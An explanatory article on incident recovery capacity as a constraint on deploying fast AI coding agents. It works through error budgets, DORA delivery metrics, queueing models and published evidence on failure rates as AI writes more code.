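# Incident recovery capacity as a limit on deploying fast AI agents

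## How software changes are released, fail and are repaired

Incident recovery capacity is the number of bad software changes that an organization can detect, contain and repair in a given period without exceeding the harm it accepts. It matters wherever engineers often change live systems, because some changes break things. AI agents, which carry out multi-step work with tools such as code editors and test suites, have made it more pressing because they can write changes much faster than people can. Somebody still has to notice the bad changes and undo them.

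### From an edit to a live system

Suppose an engineer at an online shop wants to change how the checkout applies discount codes. She edits the code and commits the edit to version control, a shared record of every past version of the code. She then opens a pull request, which is a proposal to add her edit to the main code, and a colleague reviews it. Meanwhile, an automated system builds the program and runs tests on it. If the reviewer approves and the tests pass, she merges the edit into the main code.

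A merged change does not reach users until it is deployed. A deployment releases one or more merged changes to production, meaning the systems that users rely on. Google's *Canarying Releases*, a chapter of the company's guidance on running large services, recommends automating builds, tests and deployments, and including only small, self-contained changes in each release. Some defects still reach production because test environments never match it exactly and tests rarely cover every case.

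Engineers can limit the damage from such a defect. In a canary release, they send the change to a small share of traffic first and compare the results with the rest before releasing it more widely. In Google's worked example, a faulty version fails 20% of the requests it handles, but the overall error rate is only 1% because the canary takes 5% of traffic. A feature flag is a switch that turns one piece of functionality on or off without a new deployment. The shop could deploy the discount code switched off, turn it on for a few customers, and turn it off again if their orders fail.

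### Failure and repair

Suppose the shop uses neither device, and the new code mishandles one kind of discount, so 2% of orders fail. The deployment goes out at 10:00 and the failures start at once, but nobody notices until monitoring raises an alert at 10:25. The responder, the person or agent who diagnoses and repairs an incident, takes until 10:40 to work out that every failing order passes through the new code. The responder then rolls back the change, returning the service to its previous state, and the failures stop by 10:50.

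Half of those 50 minutes passed before anyone knew there was a problem, and the rollback took only ten. The figures are invented, but they show why a fast rollback doesn't guarantee a short incident. Harm can also begin long after the deployment. If the fault affected only a promotion that starts on Saturday, it would be a latent defect until then, live but not yet causing visible harm. By Saturday the team might have deployed a dozen other changes, and the responder would have to check more of them to find the cause.

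The alternative to rollback is fix-forward, which means repairing the failure with a new change instead of undoing the old one. Google describes a service that cannot be rolled back to a known good version. The service's engineers have to find the defect, patch it and deploy the patch while the outage continues, which almost certainly prolongs the harm to users.

After service is restored, somebody still has to find the cause, correct it and send the corrected change through the whole chain again, because the rollback removed the discount feature along with the fault. *Example Error Budget Policy* (Thurgood, 2018), a Google template, requires the team to write a postmortem and take on at least one top-priority repair of the underlying cause if a single incident uses more than 20% of a service's error budget over four weeks.

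An error budget is how much a service may fail in a given period. Thurgood calculates it as 1 minus the reliability target, so a service with a 99.9% target and a million requests in four weeks may fail 1,000 of them. Measured as time, a 99.9% target allows 43.2 minutes of total outage in 30 days. The shop's incident failed 2% of orders for 50 minutes, which is equivalent to one minute of total outage if traffic was even. If every order had failed for those 50 minutes, that one deployment would have exceeded the month's budget. Under Thurgood's policy, all changes to a service that has exceeded its budget must stop, except security fixes and the most urgent repairs, until the service is back within its target.

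The budget exists to settle disputes between product developers and reliability engineers. Google's *Embracing Risk* explains that the company judges the developers largely on how fast they ship and the engineers on how little breaks, so the two groups want different things from every release. With an agreed budget, they can decide without relying on who negotiates better. Tying the budget to releases makes sense because, by Thurgood's figures, changes cause roughly 70% of Google's outages.

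### The five delivery metrics

Most published evidence on how often changes fail and how quickly teams recover uses terms from DORA (DevOps Research and Assessment). This research program joined Google Cloud in 2018 and surveys software professionals every year. *DORA’s software delivery performance metrics* (Harvey) sets out five metrics in two groups.

| Metric | What it measures | Group |
|---|---|---|
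| Change lead time | Time from committing a change to running it in production | Throughput |
| Deployment frequency | Deployments in a period, or the time between them | Throughput |
| Failed deployment recovery time | Time to recover from a deployment that fails and needs immediate intervention | Throughput |
| Change failure rate | Share of deployments that fail and need immediate repair | Instability |
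| Rework rate | Share of deployments that are unplanned and made because of an incident in production | Instability |

The shop's 10:00 deployment raises its change failure rate. If the team later rushes out a corrected version, that unplanned deployment raises its rework rate. If three out of ten deployments are unplanned, the rework rate is 30% (Fenton, 2025, *The DORA 4 key metrics become 5*).

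DORA's *Accelerate State of DevOps* (2024) counts a deployment as failed only if it causes a problem in production, where users can encounter it. If a test stops a faulty change earlier, the process has worked. DX, a company that measures developer productivity, also excludes known bugs that can wait for the next release. The change failure rate therefore leaves out latent defects until they cause harm. Two teams might well score a bad canary release differently, since it reaches real users but only a few of them.

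DORA's list of metrics has changed over the years, including its measure of recovery. Harvey (2026), in *A history of DORA's software delivery metrics*, traces the list back to 2014, when the researchers began with four variables: deployment frequency, lead time, change failure rate and mean time to recover, also known as mean time to restore (MTTR). MTTR covered every outage, whatever its cause, so an earthquake at a data center and a botched release went into the same average. In 2023 DORA replaced it with failed deployment recovery time. The new survey question, printed in DORA's *Accelerate State of DevOps Report 2023* (2023), covers only service that degrades after a change to production. The abbreviation MTTR had also caused confusion, because people disagreed about whether the M stood for mean or median.

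The newer measure is better for studying agents because it isolates failures caused by an organization's own changes. However, it omits hardware and supplier failures, which the same responders also handle, leaving them less time for bad deployments.

DORA added rework rate to its metrics in 2024. Change failure rate had always correlated with the other metrics but did not form a single factor with them. The researchers suspected that it was a proxy for the amount of repair work a team has to do. To test this, they asked respondents how many deployments in the previous six months had been unplanned fixes for user-visible bugs. The answers and the change failure rate together formed a reliable, separate factor.

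In the same revision, DORA moved recovery time to the throughput group, because it now treats throughput as the speed of all updates, including those made in response to a failure. Fenton, who works for the deployment-software company Octopus Deploy, agrees with the change. He argues that a team with a short lead time can send an emergency repair through its ordinary chain, while teams that depend on shortcuts for emergencies tend to introduce more problems than they solve. This argument fits fix-forward better than rollback, which can be done without writing or reviewing anything new. A short lead time also did not help the shop between 10:00 and 10:25.

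In DORA's *State of AI-assisted Software Development* (2025), a survey of nearly 5,000 people, about 21% of respondents said they generally recover from a failed deployment in under an hour, and 57%, including that 21%, said they recover within a day. About 15% need more than a week. About 38% put their change failure rate above 16%. Respondents estimated these figures for their own systems rather than taking them from logs, so the results are better for rough orders of magnitude than for fine comparisons.

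### Speed with stability

Before AI agents, DORA's best-known result was that high performers do well on both speed and stability. The finding, first reported in 2015, contradicted the common belief that teams must trade one for the other. In the 2024 survey, the top group, 19% of respondents, deployed several times a day, had a 5% change failure rate and recovered in under an hour. The bottom group, 25% of respondents, deployed between once a month and once every six months, had a 40% change failure rate and took between a week and a month to recover.

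The usual explanation is that teams that release often put fewer changes into each release. Harvey argues that small changes are easier to reason about and recover from. If one of forty changes in a deployment is bad, the responder has to search for it, and rolling back the deployment also removes the thirty-nine good ones. Automation probably contributes too, because a team that wants to deploy daily has to automate deployment, which makes it faster and more repeatable.

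The pattern has exceptions, even in DORA's own data. In 2024, a group that deployed between once a day and once a week reported a 20% change failure rate, while one that deployed between once a week and once a month reported 10%. DORA called the faster group "high" performers and the slower one "medium", but acknowledges that there may be no universal answer to which is better.

The correlation between frequent deployment and stability may not mean that deploying often makes teams stable, either. The fast and stable teams mostly became fast by making smaller changes and automating the release process, and both practices make failures less damaging. An organization that deploys more often because agents write more code might also be stable, especially if the agents' changes are small, but the correlation among those earlier teams can't establish that.

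### What agents change

An agent could do the shop engineer's whole job up to the pull request, from reading the request to editing the code and writing and running tests. With more autonomy, meaning freedom to act without a person approving each step, it could also merge and deploy. In many teams the people who write changes also repair them, so hiring a developer adds capacity for both, but adding an agent that only writes code doesn't add repair capacity.

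Suppose agents increase the shop's deployments from 100 a month to 400, and their code is as good as the engineers', so 5% of deployments still fail. The same responders now face 20 failures a month instead of five, but the change failure rate is still 5% and doesn't reflect the increase. The rate can also rise without any individual change getting worse, if the shop packs more changes into each deployment. *How AI Changes DevOps Performance* (Alenezi, 2026) makes the general point that these metrics depend on batching and deployment pace as well as quality.

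Alenezi also distinguishes AI-generated code from agentic AI, which surveys usually group together. The first term describes the change, while the second describes who does the work, which can include repairing builds, diagnosing incidents and rolling back. Agents can therefore add to recovery capacity as well as to the load on it, but whether they add enough is an empirical question. InfoQ's *Spotify More Than Doubled Monthly Code Changes as AI Accelerated Development* (2026) reports that Spotify's monthly merged changes more than doubled with AI-assisted development and that the company changed its rollback capacity, among other things, in response.

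The binding constraint on this process is the one limit that, if loosened, would let the whole process go faster. Loosening any other limit achieves little. DORA's 2023 report gives an example. Teams with faster code reviews had 50% higher delivery performance, but a team whose reviews are already fast and whose delays are elsewhere should expect little from speeding them up further.

The thesis to be tested is that recovery capacity is the binding constraint on how fast agents can safely change live systems. People who study software delivery already make similar claims. Google Cloud (2025) holds that more change volume leads to instability without strong testing, version control and fast feedback. *DORA 2025* (2025), by RedMonk, an analyst firm that counts Google among its clients, emphasizes systems that a team can restore to a known good state. In his foreword to DORA's 2025 report, Gene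 Kim writes that control systems must speed up when AI speeds up development. He cites the Nyquist stability criterion for the rule that a controller must run at least twice as fast as what it controls, but the factor of two comes from the sampling theorem, which concerns how often one must measure a signal to reconstruct it. His point still works as an analogy, but it doesn't establish how fast recovery has to be.

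The main rival view puts the limit earlier, at code review. Develocity's *A Model of the AI-Native SDLC* (software development lifecycle) places the bottleneck for most organizations in verifying and reviewing what agents build, with release as a further obstacle where it is a separate stage. *Your AI software factory has an inventory problem* (Confident Commit, 2026), a newsletter from the testing company CircleCI, finds that starting work has become easier but reviewing, validating and integrating it have not kept up. *AI-generated changes create review bottlenecks in software delivery* (Pogorelec, 2026) cites a JetBrains study that found pressure on reviewers.

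A shortage of reviewers delays changes before they reach users, while a shortage of recovery capacity shows up only after release and harms users. The two limits also affect each other. Responders don't have to repair the faults that reviewers catch, so an organization that relaxes review to clear its queue shifts some of the work to responders. Faster review should let an organization deploy more often within its error budget if review is the binding constraint. If recovery capacity is the constraint instead, reviewing faster without catching more faults will mostly cause the next incident to reach responders sooner.

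## How failure rate and recovery time limit the rate of change

An organization runs out of recovery capacity when its failures do more harm than it accepts or need more hours of work than its responders have. Each condition limits how many changes the organization can make in a week, and the lower of the two limits applies.

### The harm limit

The harm from a failed change is roughly the share of users it hits (s) multiplied by the time from the first failed request to restored service (R). If a share p of changes fail, the average change, good or bad, costs p × s × R minutes of full outage. Dividing the error budget for the period (B) by that cost gives the harm limit:

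changes per period = B / (p × s × R)

A hotel-booking service with a 99.9% target, for example, has a budget of 43.2 minutes per 30 days, or 10.08 minutes a week. Its engineers deploy every change separately, and 2.5% of changes fail. Each failure affects 5% of users for 30 minutes, which uses 1.5 minutes of the budget. The average change therefore uses 0.0375 minutes, so the budget allows about 269 changes a week.

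The service currently makes 200 changes a week, which use about 32 minutes of the budget in 30 days. If agents doubled the number to 400 and the quality stayed the same, the changes would use about 64 minutes, about 50% more than the target allows. To stay within the budget, responders would have to restore service in 20 minutes instead of 30, which would raise the limit to 403 changes a week.

Treynor, Dahlin and colleagues (2017), in *The Calculus of Service Availability*, did the same calculation for a Google-style service but solved for recovery time. A 99.99% target allows 53 minutes of outage a year, and they reserve 26 of those for failures in five services it depends on. They expect one full outage a year and three that each affect a fifth of the service, equivalent to 1.6 full outages in total. The remaining 27 minutes therefore allow 17 minutes per full outage, made up of two for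 monitoring to raise an alert, five for the responder to start work and ten for the repair. If the booking service also reserved half its budget for failures in services it depends on, its harm limit would drop to 134, below the 200 it is already at.

Because p, s and R are multiplied together, halving any one of them doubles the limit. Treynor and colleagues advise teams to reduce the size of their outages if they can't recover fast enough. The booking service could allow 400 changes without recovering faster if canary releases cut the share of users affected from 5% to 3.3%.

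A team could also ignore the limit. Under Thurgood's policy of halting changes once the budget is spent, a team making 400 changes a week would use up a 30-day budget in about 20 days and make no changes for the other ten. It would still average 269 changes a week over the 30 days.

### The work limit

Restoring service is only part of the work. If the follow-up to each failure, from finding the cause to sending out a corrected change, takes H hours and responders have C hours a week for it, the work limit is:

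changes per week = C / (p × H)

The booking service has one repair team, which works 80 hours a week in two shifts and spends six hours on each failure. It can therefore handle the failures from about 533 changes a week. The harm limit is lower, at 269 changes a week, so it sets the maximum. A second repair team would raise that maximum only if it also shortened outages.

Both formulas divide by the failure rate, so it doesn't affect which limit is lower. Without that division, each formula gives a number of failures per week. The budget allows 6.7, and the team can follow up on 13.3. The smaller number is the service's recovery capacity, and dividing it by the failure rate gives the number of changes the service can make per week.

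Better testing, which lowers p, raises both limits. Faster rollback and canary releases raise only the harm limit, because a fault that reached few users for a few minutes can take as long to explain as a larger one. An organization that gets good at containing failures should therefore expect its repair team to become the binding constraint. If the booking service cut its recovery time to 20 minutes and the share of users affected to 2.5%, its harm limit would be 806, above the repair team's limit of 533.

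Michael Nygard, who writes about software reliability, expects version control, builds, tests and deployment to be the binding constraint on AI-driven development. Evidence is needed to determine whether they or recovery capacity is the tighter limit. He also points out that defects create more work, which he calls failure demand. Each failed change at the booking service needs a corrected one, which may also fail, so 400 planned changes become about 410. At the 40% failure rate of the bottom group in DORA's 2024 survey, they would become 667.

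### Why queues grow before the team is full

Little's law connects the number of incidents open at once with how long they last:

open incidents = arrival rate × duration

Little's law applies to anything that arrives, stays for a while and leaves, such as shoppers in a supermarket. *Little's Law as Viewed on Its 50th Anniversary* (Little, 2011) gives a short proof. On a graph of the number of open incidents against time, each incident adds one to the height of the line for as long as it stays open, so the area under the line equals the total duration of all the incidents. Dividing that area by the length of the period gives the average number open, and dividing it by the number of incidents gives their average duration. The law holds for a finite period, for uneven arrivals and for any order of repair.

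The harm limit is a cap on the average number of outages open at once. By Little's law, that average equals the rate at which outages start multiplied by their average duration. At 200 changes a week, the booking service has five half-hour outages, so an average of 0.015 are open at any moment. Each outage affects 5% of users, so a 99.9% target allows an average of 0.02. At 400 changes a week, with the same failure rate and recovery time, the average is 0.03, which is over the limit.

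Little notes that his law is for measuring, not forecasting. It doesn't predict how long follow-ups will take if failures become more frequent, because part of that time is spent waiting for the team to finish earlier ones. Estimating the wait requires a model of the queue. In the simplest model, failures arrive at random, the team handles one at a time, and the time spent working on each follows an exponential distribution. The mean wait is then H × ρ / (1 − ρ), where ρ is the share of its hours that the team spends on follow-up.

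| Changes a week | Failures a week | Outage in 30 days | Team's hours in use | Mean wait for follow-up |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 200 | 5 | 32 minutes | 37.5% | 3.6 hours |
| 269 | 6.7 | 43 minutes | 50% | 6.1 hours |
| 400 | 10 | 64 minutes | 75% | 18 hours |
| 500 | 12.5 | 80 minutes | 94% | 90 hours |

Doubling the changes from 200 to 400 makes the wait five times as long. Waits are counted in the team's working hours, so an 18-hour wait is longer than a full day of two shifts. At 500 changes, still below the work limit, the average wait is more than a week.

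The wait rises so sharply because the team can't save idle hours for later. If nothing fails on Monday and three changes fail on Tuesday, the third still has to wait for the other two. A team with plenty of slack catches up before the next burst of failures, but a team that is busy 94% of the time usually doesn't, so each burst adds to the delay from the one before. At the work limit of 533, the queue would grow without end, so any team that wants its follow-ups done promptly has to stay well below it.

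A few very long repairs lengthen the mean wait even if the average repair time stays at six hours. *Operations, Maintenance, and Industrial Scaling of MW-Class Orbital Data Centers* (2026) gives the Pollaczek–Khinchine formula, in which the mean wait depends on the average of the squared repair times. The paper is about robots that replace parts in orbit, but the formula holds for any single repair team whose jobs arrive at random. Suppose the booking service makes 400 changes a week. If every repair took exactly six hours, the mean wait would be nine hours. If 19 out of 20 repairs took four hours and the other took 44, the average repair time would still be six hours, but the mean wait would be 28 hours.

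A late follow-up doesn't necessarily prolong an outage, since a rollback may have ended it already. But until the follow-up is done, the unexplained cause could lead to another outage, and the feature that the rollback removed stays off. The two limits also interact if the people doing follow-ups handle new outages too. If a busy team took ten minutes longer to restore service, the harm limit would fall from 269 to 202.

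### Larger deployments

In the example so far, each change is deployed separately, but teams often combine changes into batches. DORA suggested in 2024 that AI was making these batches larger. Alenezi hypothesizes that AI-generated code lengthens recovery partly because of larger batches and partly because its faults are harder to diagnose.

Suppose the booking service groups its 400 changes into 40 deployments of ten. A deployment fails if any of its changes is bad, so 22% of deployments fail, or about nine a week instead of ten. If the responder can roll back the whole deployment without knowing which change is at fault, the outage doesn't have to last any longer.

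The follow-up takes longer because the team has to find the bad change among ten and put the nine good ones back. If this adds two hours to the usual six, the team is busy 89% of the time and the mean wait rises from 18 hours to about 68. If engineers hold back deployments until the team catches up, merged changes accumulate, and the next deployment is larger and harder to diagnose. Where rollback is impossible, the team has to search for the bad change during the outage, so R also grows and the harm limit falls.

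### Services that depend on one another

A user's request may pass through many services, and Nygard points out that it fails if any of them breaks. If the services fail independently, the share of requests that succeed is the product of the services' success rates. Nygard warns that a system of many small services under constant deployment will feel 88% available instead of 99%. He doesn't say how many services, but thirteen that each work 99% of the time would produce that result.

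Nygard (2009), in *reliability math*, earlier derived the rule for a site with one web server, one application server and one database server. He estimated that each had between a 60.6% and a 93.5% chance of surviving a year without a failure. He then multiplied three random draws from that range, repeated this 10,000 times, and got a 28.9% to 62.6% chance that the whole site would survive the year without a failure. He calls this availability, but a site that fails once a year and recovers within an hour is available about 99.99% of the time. The rule gives availability only if each number multiplied is the share of time a component is working or the share of requests it handles successfully, since those shares already account for recovery.

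If a booking needs ten services and each just meets a 99.9% target, only about 99% of bookings succeed. Every team is within its own failure allowance, but the user sees ten times as many failures as any one team does. To keep the whole booking at 99.9%, the ten teams would have to share the limit of 269 changes a week, or about 27 each. Treynor and colleagues suggest, as a rule of thumb, that each of a service's critical dependencies, typically five to ten of them, should have a tenth of the service's failure allowance.

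Nygard's warning also applies to deployments that go well. If a service stops abruptly each time engineers replace it with a new version, the requests it was handling fail. Suppose every deployment at the booking service interrupts all requests for two seconds. That adds 0.033 minutes per deployment, almost as much as failures add on average, and cuts the harm limit from 269 to 142. Engineers could reduce this interruption by letting the old version finish its requests before it stops, but not by rolling back faster.

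The product is a rough guide at best. *Availability with dependencies*, guidance from Amazon Web Services, treats such calculations as accurate only to an order of magnitude. A service can also keep running without some of its dependencies, for example by showing stored hotel prices when the price service is down.

### Failures with a common cause

Nygard (2011), in *Reliability Engineering Matters (Except when it doesn’t)*, calls it a fallacy to multiply probabilities as if failures were independent. One failure can make another more likely, and something outside the model can cause both. For services in a chain, actual availability can be higher than the product predicts, because ten services that fail at the same moment cause users one outage instead of ten. It can also be lower, if the services' individual figures omit the shared cause. For backup copies, assuming independence overstates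 availability. Treynor and colleagues calculate that three independent copies of some data, each available 99.9% of the time, would together reach nine nines, but they say the correlation is never zero and the real figure is far lower.

On April 23, 2026, a defect in GitHub's merge queue, which combines approved pull requests, caused the queue to undo earlier changes as it merged new ones. Vladimir Fedorov, GitHub's chief technology officer, reported that the defect affected 2,092 pull requests in 658 repositories, and that the company could not safely repair all of them automatically. Many unrelated teams therefore had to find bad changes at the same time, even though their own code was not at fault.

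Failures in cloud services often share a cause. *Assess and Summarize* (2023), a study of more than 6,000 outages, found that a quarter of them had over ten associated incidents, which take up responders' time. In *Cloud Uptime Archive*, Talluri, Niewenhuis and colleagues (2025) examined a year of reports from Microsoft's and Google's clouds and traced most multi-region outages to configuration errors. They also found that web and cloud services fail more on weekdays, with peaks from Tuesday to Thursday in several datasets, and suspect that new deployments are the reason. Agents that share a model and instructions may well repeat one mistake across many changes, which would make clusters of incidents more likely.

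Clustering makes bad months more frequent, but it doesn't change the average harm if the number of failures and the harm from each stay the same. At the limit of 269 changes a week, the booking service would average 28.8 failures in 30 days, and 29 would put it over budget. Even if failures were independent, it would go over budget about half the time at that rate and about 7% of the time at 200 changes a week.

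If the same failures came in groups of five, the chance of overrunning at 200 changes a week would rise to 26%. To bring it back to 7%, the service would have to slow to about 130 changes a week, less than half of its harm limit. The mean wait for repair at 200 changes would also rise to about 23 hours, longer than the 18 hours for 400 changes with independent failures. The wait would be shorter if one repair fixed all five failures, as it might when a single bad library caused them.

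### A failure rate that moves with the rate of change

Both formulas treat p as fixed, but the rate of change can affect it. Fedorov writes that agent-driven development has accelerated sharply since December 2025. According to Fedorov, GitHub began a plan in October to increase its capacity tenfold, and by February it was designing for thirty times its scale. A single pull request can involve storage, permissions, search and databases. Under heavy load, queues grow, failed requests return as retries, and one slow component can disrupt several products. GitHub (2026) reports that five incidents still degraded its services in August as growth continued. GitHub's problem is load on a shared platform rather than bad code in one team's changes, but teams also need that platform to make repairs.

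If the booking service's failure rate p rose from 2.5% to 3.5% as changes doubled to 400, those changes would use 90 minutes of budget in 30 days instead of 64. Cutting recovery time to 20 minutes would no longer be enough, because the changes would still use 60 minutes of budget.

The opposite can happen if agents take on mainly safe work. Suppose the extra 200 changes were corrections to help pages and similar small edits, of which only 1% fail. The service would then have seven failures a week and use 45 minutes, barely over its budget. An organization should therefore estimate p separately for different kinds of change, including when it uses these limits to decide how much agents may do alone.

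### Average harm and very large outages

The harm limit uses the average share of users hit multiplied by the average duration, which understates the harm if widespread failures also last longer. Talluri and colleagues found a correlation of 0.3 between severity and duration in user reports and in player counts from online games, but none in reports from web operators. The effect of such a correlation on the limit depends on how much both quantities vary. If each had a standard deviation equal to its average, a correlation of 0.3 would lower the booking service's limit from 269 to 207. If the standard deviations were twice the averages, the limit would be 122.

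The median recovery time can also be far below the average. In *Meet Alice. Alice is impatient*, Brooker (2026) gives an example in which half of all recoveries take 30 minutes or less, one in a hundred takes ten hours or more, and the average is just over an hour. If the booking service had mistaken that 30-minute median for its average, its true harm limit would be 117.

Brooker, an engineer at Amazon Web Services, adds that customers in this example experience an outage of about six hours, because a longer outage affects more of them. Six hours is the average full length of the outage a customer encounters. His own formula gives about three hours because it includes only the time left after the customer arrives.

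Even the average is hard to measure. In the blog post *MTTR* (Surfing Complexity, 2024), Lorin Hochstein simulated a year of incidents, 25 a month, with recovery times drawn from a long-tailed distribution whose true average was 15 minutes. The monthly average began below five minutes, rose to about twelve, fell again and jumped in the last month, although the process never changed. A team that took five minutes as its recovery time would calculate a harm limit three times too high. Davidovič, in *Incident Metrics in SRE*, used simulations at Google to argue that mean recovery times are poorly suited to decisions and trend analysis. Hochstein would reject such averages altogether. He argues in *Fun with incident data and statistical process control* (Surfing Complexity, 2025) that a sample average can't describe a process that is not under statistical control.

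This objection is serious for anyone who wants to set a limit of exactly 269, but the calculation can still rule out rates that are too high. Nygard argues that reliability models in general can show when a system is definitely not fine, though they can't confirm that it is. At 400 changes a week and 30 minutes per recovery, ordinary failures alone put the booking service over its budget.

Rare disasters also lower the harm limit. Suppose one failure in 200 takes the whole booking service down for four hours. The average harm per failure rises from 1.5 minutes to 2.7, and the harm limit falls from 269 changes a week to 150. At 200 changes a week, such an outage happens about once in 40 weeks and uses more than five months of budget. The team has about an even chance of going half a year without one, and during that time it would have no evidence in its records that 269 was too high. It would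 get a safer limit by adding a hypothetical outage to those records, larger than any it has had.

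## What happened to failures and recovery as AI wrote more code

The booking service is a hypothetical example. Whether AI has pushed real organizations closer to their limits depends on how many more failures they now have and whether each one takes longer to repair. Most of the published figures come from companies that sell AI, engineering analytics or deployment tools, so it matters how each company got its numbers.

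### What developers report

In 2024 DORA, whose surveys go back furthest, estimated that a 25% increase in AI adoption was associated with lower throughput and 7.2% lower delivery stability. That estimate is now mostly of historical interest because the tools and how people use them have changed so much since. TechTarget (2025) reports that AI adoption among the developers DORA surveys rose from 76% in 2024 to 90% in 2025.

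In DORA's 2025 survey, more AI use was associated with higher throughput but still with more instability. The estimate, which RedMonk quotes, compares two people who share the same traits, environment and processes but use AI to different degrees. It doesn't track teams before and after they adopted AI, and it relies on respondents' reports about their own systems. Google, which runs DORA, sells AI tools, so it has little reason to exaggerate the instability.

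Recovery time is only one part of DORA's throughput measure, so higher throughput doesn't mean that teams recovered faster. They could have recovered more slowly and still scored higher by deploying more often.

DORA found no evidence that instability does less damage where people use AI more. Instability was still associated with worse product performance and more burnout. DORA was testing an argument some people make for accepting more instability, which is that AI might also let teams fix problems so quickly that users hardly notice. The result counts against the idea that AI has made recovery much faster, but only indirectly, since many other things affect product performance and burnout.

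Harvey told TechTarget that he wasn't surprised throughput improved before stability, because teams are always under pressure to move faster. DORA's 2026 guide, *The ROI of AI-assisted Software Development*, treats the extra instability as part of a "J-curve", a temporary dip before performance rises. So far, DORA's surveys have shown the gain in throughput but not the return to stability.

The guide, which DORA wrote with a Google Cloud consulting team, takes the link between AI and instability from the 2025 survey and assumes the numbers in its sample calculation, so it adds no new measurements of failures. In that calculation, an organization goes from 50 deployments a year to 56, its change failure rate rises from 5% to 6%, each failure takes four hours to repair, and an hour of downtime costs $100,000. Downtime rises from 10 hours a year to 13.4, which costs an extra $344,000. If the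 failure rate had stayed at 5%, the additional deployments would have cost $120,000.

The calculation uses a repair time of four hours both before and after the organization adopted AI, so it leaves out any effect of AI on recovery. If repairs took five hours after adoption, the extra cost would be $680,000, about twice as much.

DORA also reasons that developers lose less time to instability than they gain in effectiveness, because AI's estimated effect on effectiveness is larger than its estimated effect on instability. This doesn't follow, because both effects are measured in standard deviations of survey scores, and a standard deviation of one score can be worth many more hours than a standard deviation of the other.

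Harness commissioned another survey, reported in its *The AI Velocity Paradox*, and the results support the case for the deployment tools it sells. Among developers who use AI coding tools several times a day, 69% said they often have deployment problems when AI-generated code is involved. But 45% of these developers deploy at least daily, compared with 15% of those who use the tools weekly. Deploying more often gives them more chances to see a problem, so frequent problems don't imply that a larger share of their deployments fail.

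### Failures per change in engineering records

Faros, which sells software for measuring and controlling AI-assisted development, based *The Acceleration Whiplash* (2026) on data from engineering systems rather than a survey. It covers two years of records on 22,000 developers in more than 4,000 teams, and compares each team's two quarters of lowest AI adoption with its two quarters of highest adoption. Incidents per pull request were 242.7% higher in the high-adoption quarters, and monthly incidents were 57.9% higher.

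It is hard to see how both figures can describe the same teams. They could both be true only if the number of pull requests fell by more than half, but Faros also reports that each developer merged 16.2% more of them. Adjusting the rise in monthly incidents for that increase gives only 36% more incidents per pull request. Faros also reports that the number of completed tasks with a pull request attached rose by 210% per team. Adjusting for that increase instead would mean that incidents per change fell by about half.

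The figures may come from different groups of companies, since Faros required data from only six companies to report a measure. Averaging percentages could also have inflated the result. Suppose two teams each merge 100 pull requests in both periods. The first team goes from one incident to five, a 400% increase, and the second goes from 20 to 18, a 10% decrease. The average change is a 195% increase, although total incidents rose only from 21 to 23.

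Faros left out measures that had no statistically significant correlation with AI use, so its results look more dramatic than a full list would. Larger pull requests may also explain part of the deterioration. The average pull request grew by 51.3%, while bugs per pull request rose by 28.7%, so bugs per line of code may have fallen. Faros says it plans to check whether the rise in bugs and incidents persists after adjusting for size.

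*The J-Curve Is Not a Waiting Game* (2026), a blog post, credits the 242.7% figure to DORA's guide, but DORA did not measure it. The post lists the figure beside a rise in change failure rate from 5% to 6%, which the guide presents as an assumption.

Change failure rates show less of a pattern. Reock's *State of AI Impact in Engineering* uses data up to June 2026 from more than 500 organizations that are customers of his employer, DX. AI wrote about 52% of their code in the latest quarter, up from 24% two quarters earlier. Some organizations' change failure rates moved by as much as three percentage points, in either direction. The industry benchmark is 4%, so a three-point change from there means 75% more or 75% fewer failures per deployment.

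Some of this is probably chance. If an organization makes 100 deployments a quarter and each has a 4% risk of failing, its measured failure rate will move by three points or more from one quarter to the next over a third of the time. A change that large would almost never happen by chance with 1,000 deployments a quarter. Reock writes that the swings predate AI but AI has made them larger. He has no good way to test this, because AI use at these organizations is now so common that no comparison group is left.

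DX's customers with 100 to 749 engineers raised their deployment frequency by 26%, 68% and 61% in three successive quarters. If those increases compound, a customer of that size now deploys 3.4 times as often as before. If its change failure rate stayed constant, it also has 3.4 times as many failed deployments.

### Reverts at one company

The most careful study, *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026), followed 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests at a single mid-sized software company from January 2024 to April 2026. In June 2025 the company told its engineers to double their merged pull requests within a year. The company supplied the data but took no part in the analysis.

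The researchers compared each developer's output before and after they started using AI, then subtracted the change over the same months among colleagues whose AI use hadn't changed. This removes lasting differences between developers and anything that affected everyone at once, such as a holiday.

Pull requests per active developer rose from 21.2 to 44.3 a month. The researchers' main estimate is that AI raised the number to 1.46 times its earlier level, and the rest of the increase coincided with company-wide changes. The company's total pull requests rose to 3.1 times their earlier level, but the number of reviewers rose to only 1.5 times, so the load on each reviewer doubled. The share of pull requests that a human reviewed fell from 89% to 68%.

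Reverts, which are pull requests that reverse earlier ones, fell slightly as a share of all pull requests across the company, although one would expect thinner review to let through more bad changes for engineers to undo. He and colleagues estimate that, at the level of AI use developers had reached by April 2026, each developer made 1.4 times as many reverts as before and 1.8 times as many pull requests overall.

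As with failed deployments, a steady rate still means more reverts in total, and somebody has to notice and deal with the problem behind each one. Suppose a company used to merge 1,000 pull requests a month, including 20 reverts. At 3,100 pull requests and the same 2% rate, it would have 62 reverts. If the rate fell in proportion to the researchers' estimates, from 2% to about 1.6%, it would have 48, still 2.4 times as many as before.

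The increase per developer is uncertain. After controlling for calendar month, the researchers could no longer distinguish the rise in reverts at the time of AI adoption from zero.

The researchers also looked for bug fixes that the same author opened within one or two weeks of merging an AI-written change. Authors opened more fixes, but also more new features, by about the same amount. Over the longer term, bug fixes per developer rose to 2.6 times their earlier number, faster than pull requests as a whole. The researchers couldn't tell whether these fixes repaired old faults or new ones. If many of the faults were new, the revert rate understates how much repair work came with AI.

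Many failures never lead to a revert, because engineers can turn off a feature flag, redeploy an old version or fix forward instead. Engineers may also revert a harmless change because nobody wants it anymore. He and colleagues acknowledge that reverts miss defects and incidents, and they conclude only that quality did not drop suddenly. They also consider the company unusually well suited to AI, since it did not limit developers' spending on the tools and had many new code repositories.

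### Why the sources disagree

| Source | Basis | Failures counted | Relative to | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DORA | Survey of nearly 5,000 people | Failed deployments and unplanned fixes | Deployments | Higher with more AI use |
| Harness | Survey of developers | Frequent problems with AI-generated code | Respondents | 69% of the heaviest AI users |
| Faros | Records on 22,000 developers | Incidents | Pull requests | Up 242.7% |
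| Faros | Records on 22,000 developers | Incidents | Months | Up 57.9% |
| Reock | Records from over 500 organizations | Failed deployments | Deployments | Swings of up to three points either way |
| He and colleagues | Records from one company | Reverts | Pull requests | Slightly down |
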